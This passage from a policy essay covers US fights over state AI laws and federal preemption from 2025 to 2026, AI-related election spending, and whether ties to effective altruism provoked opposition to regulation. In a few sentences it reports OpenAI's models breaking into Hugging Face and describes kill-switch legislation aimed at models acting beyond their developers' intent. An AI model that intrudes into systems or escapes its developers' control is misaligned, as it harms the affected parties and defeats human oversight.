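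If that was the plan, it doesn't seem to have worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the attacks began. The AI hacking incidents that summer probably contributed more to the growing hostility than anything officials said about effective altruism.

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the White House presented an accord with AI companies the same day, and the vice-president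 praised the administration for preferring to work with companies rather than regulate them. The new term does not affect SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it.

### What the officials could fairly argue

The officials have a better case than their slogans. A few very rich, unelected people have paid for much of the research on AI catastrophe, trained many of the people who advise governments about it, and funded groups that lobby for laws. They may be sincere and still have exaggerated the danger. If so, the rules they want will raise costs and delay useful products while Chinese developers catch up. A slowdown could also hurt the stock market, which AI companies' shares have pushed up. And if every state writes its own rules, California legislators will make policy for people in Texas, who can't vote them out.

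The point about donors is partly right, as Open Philanthropy's grants show. But elected legislators passed SB 53, and the companies that opposed AI laws had rich backers too. The claim of exaggeration became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though one break-in is far less serious than human extinction. The argument about China depends on how much a law slows American developers. Licensing might have slowed them considerably. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans that they already had, so it is unlikely to reduce their lead much.

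The patchwork argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on how dangerous AI is. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption, meaning federal action that overrides or bars state laws, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so more than 90% of the saving depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

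Few of those 131 laws concern frontier models. The frontier laws come mainly from California, New York and Illinois, which have different deadlines for reporting incidents and different rules on audits. A company can handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule on each subject. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would prefer federal rules. Their preference is a good reason for Congress to pass a safety law, but not to forbid state laws without replacing them.

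### The ten-year ban and its return

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025. Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on them in that year's budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators often join the winning side once they know the result, so the margin probably exaggerates how strongly they opposed the moratorium. Still, hardly any Republicans were willing to go on record supporting it.

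SB 53 contained no safety duties at that point. Senator Wiener added them later that month. He would have had little reason to do so under the moratorium, because California could not have enforced them. The moratorium would also have undercut New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had just passed but the governor had not yet signed.

Republican lawmakers tried again that autumn to block states from enforcing their AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on 19 November that they were circulating new legislative language. SB 53, which Governor Newsom had already signed, would have remained law, but companies could have ignored its safety rules because California's attorney general could not have sued them. Congress did not adopt the language, and three weeks later Trump acted without Congress.

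### The executive order of December 2025

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose their share of the federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks. Keeping SB 53 might therefore cost California federal funds.

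The order did not suspend any state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In general, only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can override a valid state law. The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal ground.

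In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress for the preemption authority it lacked and calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection", while CCIA's president welcomed it. If Congress had followed it, weaker federal rules could have replaced California's SB 53.

#### Utah and Colorado

The administration had more success with pressure than with law. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill. It failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The letter had no legal force. Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator despite having opposed the White House on AI.

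Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant mainly to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, Colorado's legislature replaced it with a lighter law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

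The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then proposed a legal theory that could reach further. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law "impliedly" preempts laws like Colorado's, meaning that it overrides them without mentioning them, where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority. SB 53 would be harder to preempt this way than Colorado's original law, because it is not obvious what federal rule a company breaks by publishing its safety plan.

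So the biggest known loss in the states was a law against discrimination, a cause that matters much more to EA's critics on the left than to its main funders. Elsewhere, the order did not stop states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more and more often. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that spring, although CCIA had asked for a veto, and Illinois passed its frontier law in July.

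### The federal bills of 2026

Obernolte, who had rejected licensing in 2024, became the main Republican author of a federal frontier law. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers of frontier models to disclose information about them and get a form of outside audit, and barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers. In return, the draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

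The draft would have imposed nationwide an audit requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53, but it would also have suspended much of SB 53. Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI safety rules, objected to this trade-off, and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

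#### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Congresswoman Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Trahan said this change had addressed the main concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, which then backed the bill.

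The change helped SB 53 much less. The revised bill spared most kinds of state AI law but still preempted rules on catastrophic risk, the ones EA-linked groups had campaigned for. How much it preempted would depend largely on the word "new". If "new" covers only rules passed after the federal law, SB 53 would survive, but California could not easily strengthen it. If it covers anything beyond the federal rules, large parts of SB 53 and the Illinois audit requirement could be preempted. SB 53's whistleblower protections and public computing cluster seem to fall outside the three subjects.

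In exchange, the FRONTIER Act offers powers that no state has. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes emergency orders that a cabinet secretary could issue to restrict a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. That limit might have prevented the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

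#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu introduced his own bill the same day with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

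In 2024 Lieu had wanted to know what harm a law would prevent, and his July 2026 bill identifies one. It covers a "loss-of-control scenario," defined as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control, and SB 53 doesn't, so Lieu's bill would restore part of what Newsom vetoed and apply it nationally. Congress could not pass both July bills unchanged, since the FRONTIER Act would rule out a separate homeland security power to stop models on the same grounds.

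Neither bill moved quickly. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

#### Anthropic's draft

The preemption question came up again in October, when Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. TNW reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would override SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

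### A ledger of attacks and measures

In the second column, "no" means that published accounts of the measure give no sign that its backers named the movement.

| Attack or measure | EA named? | What changed in law | What did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry campaign in Congress, 2024 | No | Nothing | Developers still needed no federal licence |
| Ten-year ban on state laws, July 2025 | No | Nothing; the Senate removed it | States could still regulate AI |
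| Sacks's charge, November 2025 | Yes | Nothing | SB 53 remained due to take effect |
| Ban on state enforcement, November 2025 | No | Nothing | California could still enforce SB 53 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No | Created a litigation task force; tied some broadband money to state AI laws | State laws stayed in force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No | Nothing | Congress passed no national standard |
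| Letter about Utah's bill, 2026 | No | Nothing, but the bill died | Utah could still pass a later bill |
| Suits against Colorado, 2026 | No | Colorado weakened its AI Act | No court ruled on the claims |
| FTC proposal, July 2026 | No | Nothing | SB 53 stayed in force |
| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act, 2026 | No | Nothing yet | SB 53 stayed in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | No | Nothing yet | No general federal duty to have a shutdown switch |
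| Pentagon statements, September 2026 | Yes | Nothing | State and federal AI laws |
| Super intelligence order, September 2026 | No | Federal agencies' terminology | State laws and companies' duties |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | No | Nothing | It remained a draft |

The attacks that named effective altruism changed no law, and the pressure that succeeded in Utah and Colorado is not known to have invoked the movement. Officials may still have found the attacks useful for keeping their own side opposed to regulation, an effect that would not appear in a list of laws.

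### Federal policy in early December 2026

The administration has started working on some of the problems it accused effective altruists of exaggerating. In October Trump announced a four-member Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

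At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin. SB 53 covers much the same dangers. The Force also assigned Emil Michael to set up ways to report AI incidents, a month after he had called effective altruism dangerous. That summer's hacks had given officials plenty of reason to want incident reports, so the assignment doesn't show that the movement had persuaded them. Without a new law, officials will probably have to rely on companies to report voluntarily.

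Preemption without a federal standard now looks much less likely. Hashim and Irwin, whose publication is mostly EA-funded, called that position untenable in October, and the midterm results supported their judgment. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Smith expects state laws to keep differing but sees a chance of a federal standard.

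On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would replace the bar on new state duties with "floor preemption", which would override state laws only where they protected people less than the federal law. If the federal law gave companies seven days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive, but the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 would not. SB 53 would lose only its weaker provisions.

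A federal floor would leave companies with some of the patchwork of state laws they complain about, and CCIA was not among the groups Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill. Somebody would also have to decide which law is more protective when one state requires stricter audits and another requires faster reporting. The bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In early December, Trahan had not yet released the full text.

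## Election spending for and against AI regulation

While Congress and the White House argued over state laws, AI companies, their investors and their critics were spending money to influence who would be elected to the next Congress. They spent it mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections and which grew after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but many work alongside nonprofits that don't have to name theirs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls these nonprofits "dark money" groups.

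### The Fairshake model

The AI industry copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, because Fairshake seemed to work. It paid for expensive advertising against politicians who opposed crypto, which showed others that they might lose elections if they tried to regulate it. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists Fairshake's main targets in 2024. Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, $10 million against Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, and all three lost.

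The crypto advertisements campaigned on other issues, so they didn't need to persuade anyone about crypto. AI groups used the same technique in 2026. Fortune (2026) found that AI and crypto super PACs in the Illinois primaries mostly promised voters that their candidates would fight President Trump. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an AI super PAC in Texas promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Its advertisement mentioned technology investment but not AI.

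Piper argues that this works only on subjects most voters ignore, and that AI is no longer one of them.

### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz, which had helped fund Fairshake, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. According to Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, the other backers are the investor Ron Conway, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Its two leaders are Josh Vlasto, who had been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a Republican digital firm. Meta announced a separate super PAC for California the same week.

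Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes an interview in which Vlasto and Moffatt described the group as the "counterforce" to a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. The group supports Democratic candidates through Think Big and Republican candidates through American Mission.

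The organisation said it had $100 million at its launch. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Brockman planned to give $25 million more but withdrew the offer after OpenAI employees objected. According to Hashim and Irwin, a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted having given anything.

By mid-October Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million on races, and it finished the election with just over $20 million. Together those figures fall far short of the $100 million in launch money, some of which may have been pledges. Some also went on costs that don't count as supporting or opposing a candidate. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the group's two party arms had paid $38.7 million to two new Delaware companies for advertising,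 production and consulting. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that this arrangement hides who did the work. Leading the Future says its practices are legal, and the FEC doesn't have enough members to rule on the complaint.

### The safety groups and their donors

Public First launched a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Like that group, it has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's sister nonprofit, Public First Action (WYSU (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

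*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections. This condition restricts campaign spending less than it appears to, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for staff and public education can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action doesn't publish a list of those donors, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the condition made.

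Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers support, has raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit. It has opposed some Democrats, and others in the party warn that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending in October.

Some individuals gave directly. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) spoke to Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. Eliosoff had seen crypto money shape candidates' positions in 2024 and feared that politicians would stop speaking freely if a rich and "ruthless" group might target them.

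| Donor | Side | Tie to EA |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Industry | None apparent |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Industry | None apparent |
| Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale | Industry | None apparent |
| Anthropic | Safety | Early funding and founders' careers; also a commercial interest |
| Dario Amodei | Safety | Career and personal ties |
| Jacob Eliosoff | Safety | Active in the movement |
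| Aryan Bhatt, Redwood Research | Safety | Works for an EA-funded organisation |
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, OpenAI | Safety | None apparent |
| Guardrails Alliance's donors | Safety | No general tie documented |

Curi names Coefficient Giving, the EA movement's main funder, as a funder of AI safety groups but not as a campaign donor. The biggest known source of campaign money on the safety side is therefore a company with old EA ties.

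### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. As a state legislator he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and in 2026 he ran for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

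Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in his victory speech Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

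Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The attacks surely made Bores better known, but so did the millions that Public First spent on him. Leading the Future also deserves little credit for Bores's defeat, because Lasher was the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million.

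Leading the Future's target lost, but the winner supported much the same rules. Public First didn't get the champion it had paid for either.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending range from about $20 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The two main networks' spending for and against Bores |
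| $27 million | Rogelberg | All AI groups' spending on Bores: $19 million for, $8 million against |
| Over $40 million | Sataua | All outside spending on the Manhattan primary |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | The two main networks' spending in all primaries |
| $79 million | Sataua | AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate races |
| $48 million | Curi | Safety groups and individual safety donors, to mid-October |
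| $29 million and $21 million | Rouhandeh | Direct spending on candidates by pro-AI and AI-sceptic groups, to late October |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to groups on both sides, whether spent or not |
| $250 million | White | AI and crypto super PACs together |

The best total for congressional races is $79 million, which *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) takes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. This total is consistent with the largest figure in the table, $250 million for crypto and AI combined. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's share of that at about $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

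*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives a figure of $21 million for sceptics, which is almost certainly too low as a total for the safety side. Only $11 million of it supported candidates, less than Public First spent on Bores alone. Rogelberg had already reported in June nearly $28 million from safety groups, compared with $22 million from their opponents. So the safety side probably spent more on candidates, although Leading the Future started with far more money.

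### Scott Wiener's race

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. Wiener led Chan by 41% to about 29% in preliminary results from the June primary, according to *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District* (Rodríguez, 2026).

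In October Public First Action gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener. Chan questioned his independence at a debate (Zhou, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*, 2026). Wiener replied that Public First supported him because he had been the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation (Newsroom America, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*, 2026). He introduced SB 1047 well over a year before Public First existed, which supports his explanation but doesn't show how he will vote on a bill that Anthropic wants weakened.

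Wiener won a tight race. He had a clear lead before the October gift, so he might have won without it. He wants a strong federal regulator, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch, all of which go beyond SB 53, and he opposes broad preemption of state laws. In December he called for "very strong action" on AI (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He will be a freshman, and new members seldom control what Congress votes on (Pho, 2026, *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*).

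### The November results

Both networks largely avoided close races in the general election. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Sataua's list of the most competitive races includes these five bets:

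| Network | Candidate and race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R), South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R), Montana's 1st district | $590,000 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida's 25th district | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Public First | Scott Singer (R), Florida's 25th district | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
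| Public First | Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

That gives Leading the Future one win in three races and Public First one in two, too few to say which network chose better. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Democrats did very well that night and that most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost.

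Graham's race suggests that AI industry money can also hurt a candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's spending against her. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the two industries together and reports that their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Their super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that was crypto money, including $64 million in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat.

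### What a win rate leaves out

Fairshake said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. By White's count, which differs slightly, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If Fairshake had lost all 18, it could still have advertised a win rate of 80%. AI super PACs also won every safe race, so their overall win rates would be just as flattering.

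A win in a close race doesn't prove that a donor had influence, because the candidate might have won anyway and might not vote as the donor hopes. Leading the Future, a group that wants light regulation, spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran. His re-election would count as a success for the group, even though he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

Super PACs can benefit from spending on a race they lose if it frightens other politicians. Before the Manhattan primary, White told NPR that a single junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send other candidates a message (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to politicians.

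### Whether the threat worked

The main state laws passed despite the threat of election spending. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Leading the Future launched, and New York and Illinois followed. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, campaigned openly against AI super PACs and still won his primary. Members of Congress from both parties introduced frontier AI bills in the summer of 2026.

Election spending could also have had less visible effects. Legislators who decide not to write a bill rarely announce why, and governors and committees weakened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act after the super PACs appeared. But companies had also lobbied directly against both bills, and there is no public evidence that fear of election spending caused any of the cuts. Curi's donors feared that candidates would stay silent, but this shows only that the threat was believable.

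Leading the Future doesn't seem to have deterred legislators who already supported AI rules. Its effect on undecided legislators is unknown. By late 2026 the group was saying it supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". It also said that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition.

Piper's explanation, that voters care too much about AI for the crypto strategy to work, is only partly right. In the Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Much of the anger over AI in November was about data centres (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A voter who opposes a data centre nearby may have no opinion on safety frameworks, so the election results are weak evidence of demand for laws like SB 53.

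### The objection to wealthy donors

Safety advocates have long complained about the industry's money, and they now face the same complaint. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic's donations in the same total as Andreessen's and Brockman's, and argues that both sides drown out ordinary voters. In San Francisco, Mission Local called Public First Action "AI-funded" in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Guardrails Alliance has promoted a poll in which about three-quarters of likely voters in three states said they would be less likely to support a candidate helped by an AI super PAC. Many of those voters would presumably say the same about help from Public First.

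Safety donors have a partial defence. Some of them want laws that would restrict their own employers, and most voters say they want AI regulated. They also entered these races after Leading the Future had announced its $100 million, and leaving candidates without support could have made its threat more effective. But public support for regulation doesn't give Anthropic or a few rich donors a mandate to decide who gets elected to regulate AI. Even Lasher, who rejected both AI camps, had $10 million in backing from a billionaire.

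## How much of the opposition the EA connection caused

Effective altruists may have made AI regulation harder to get. That is true only if their involvement provoked opposition that the same rules would not have met with other sponsors, and if that opposition weakened or delayed regulation more than their advocacy advanced it.

Blame needs the same evidence as credit, since an official who mocks effective altruism and opposes a bill might have opposed it anyway.

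### Colorado's law as a comparison

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is a useful comparison because effective altruists are not known to have had any significant part in it. It dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, an issue the movement's main funders had mostly left to others. If the EA connection explained most of the opposition to AI laws, Colorado's should have met less opposition than California's.

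Colorado's AI law had a harder path. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's as an example. In Europe, the 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act similarly delayed the rules on hiring and education but left alone the general-purpose AI chapter that EA-linked groups had lobbied for.

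Colorado's law is an imperfect comparison. It applied to ordinary businesses that used AI for important decisions, so thousands of them had reason to complain. SB 1047 would have applied to only a few developers, yet it met fierce resistance. The sponsors' EA ties could account for some of that, but those developers included Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had commercial reasons to fight the bill and plenty of money to do it.

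The leaders of Leading the Future described their super PAC as a response to groups trying to slow AI down, which is good evidence that organised advocacy provoked organised opposition. It is weaker evidence that the connection to effective altruism did so, since AI investors would probably have resisted a campaign equally well funded by trade unions.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

The movement lost a large funder when FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and its opponents could now cite a crime. But EA-linked people had their greatest success with governments over the next thirteen months, when Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, President Biden signed his executive order on AI and the EU agreed on its rules for general-purpose AI. Ministers who wanted advice after ChatGPT's release do not seem to have avoided EA-linked people because of the scandal.

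The OpenAI board crisis probably did more damage among people in the industry. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors responsible had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of an EA charity. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The directors did not give effective altruism as a reason, but some investors concluded that its followers would wreck a company to slow it down. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest and returned with Altman. Less than two years later he helped fund Leading the Future. He also had an obvious commercial interest in light regulation, so the crisis may not have been his reason.

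Public concern about AI barely changed after the dismissal. In a YouGov (2023) poll of 1,989 American adults three days later, 43% were concerned that AI could end the human race, slightly fewer than in April.

Most Americans don't know what effective altruism is. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism, only 1–2% showed that they knew what it was.

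Among people who had heard of effective altruism, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Under a stricter test of who really knew the term, those who had also heard of FTX rated the movement lower, averaging 4.4 compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't. One percent of this sample is about 56 people, so the figures are rough. People who had heard of FTX may also have read more criticism of the movement in general.

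The label therefore can't have turned many voters against AI laws. It could still have mattered to legislators, donors and journalists, who are much more likely to know it. By autumn 2026, the left was attacking effective altruism as well as the administration was. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) argued that the movement's excesses went far beyond the AI "doomerism" Trump complained of. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) described it as Silicon Valley's excuse for hoarding wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported an uproar over the fundraising body Manifund hiring Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm and been convicted of fraud.

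Such critics don't necessarily oppose regulation. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) objects to who gets to shape the rules. Greenwood compares AI safety to a world in which the money for drone safety goes to new graduates and eccentric bloggers who fear superintelligent dogs, while experienced aviation engineers get nothing. On the left, then, the EA label may lose the advocates allies without creating opponents of AI laws.

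### What weakened the laws

| Measure | What happened | Sign that the EA label mattered | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023–24 | Congress never passed it | Press coverage of EA-funded fellows | Cost, competition with China, no major incident to point to |
| Biden's reporting rule | Trump revoked it | Senator Cruz attacked RAND's part in it | Trump revoked many of Biden's orders |
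| SB 1047 | Legislators weakened it; Newsom vetoed it | Opponents attacked the sponsors' donors | Liability, open models, the bill's focus on large models |
| SB 53 | Legislators removed audits and cut fines | None known | Companies' objections |
| New York's RAISE Act | The governor weakened it before signing | None known | California offered a lighter model |
| Britain's promised AI law | Ministers kept postponing it | None known | Doubts about the need for it, relations with Washington |
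| Colorado's AI Act | Legislators delayed and replaced it | None known | Cost to ordinary businesses, lawsuits |

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 come closest to a controlled test of how much the EA connection mattered. The bills had the same author and governor, and shared two of their three sponsors. Nick Beckstead, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, had co-founded SB 53's new sponsor, which gave that bill a closer tie to the FTX scandal than opponents had found among SB 1047's sponsors. If the EA connection had been decisive in the 2024 veto of SB 1047, it should have been at least as harmful to SB 53 in 2025, but Newsom signed SB 53.

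SB 53's much lighter duties and the support of an expert report better explain the different result. Opponents may also have paid less attention to the sponsors because they had less to lose from the bill. In that case, attacking donors was mostly a tactic that companies used when a bill was expensive enough to justify it.

Effective altruism could also have increased opposition through the rules its supporters proposed. People who fear extinction have reason to ask for liability, shutdown powers and bans on dangerous releases, all of which companies dislike more than publishing a safety plan. An advocate with no EA ties who asked for the same things would have met much the same resistance, though asking for less might have reduced it.

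The effective altruism label had its clearest effect on Paul Christiano's appointment at NIST. He got the job, but the dispute over his appointment drew attention to a new institute that needed a reputation for neutrality.

### Whether the losses exceeded the gains

Just before the veto, prediction markets put SB 1047's chance of becoming law at 33%. If, for illustration, an identical campaign with no EA ties would have had a 43% chance, then the EA connection lowered the bill's chances by ten percentage points. But without San Francisco's AI safety community there would probably have been no bill, so the community's advocates would still have raised its chances from almost nothing to 33%.

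EA involvement did more harm than good overall only if the damage it did to some measures outweighed its help to others. The federal attempts to block state AI laws could have caused that much damage, but the main frontier laws survived them. It is much more plausible that the same advocates would have achieved somewhat more without the EA label. How much more is unknown, but the California comparison suggests the difference was not large.

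### Public opinion from 2023 to 2026

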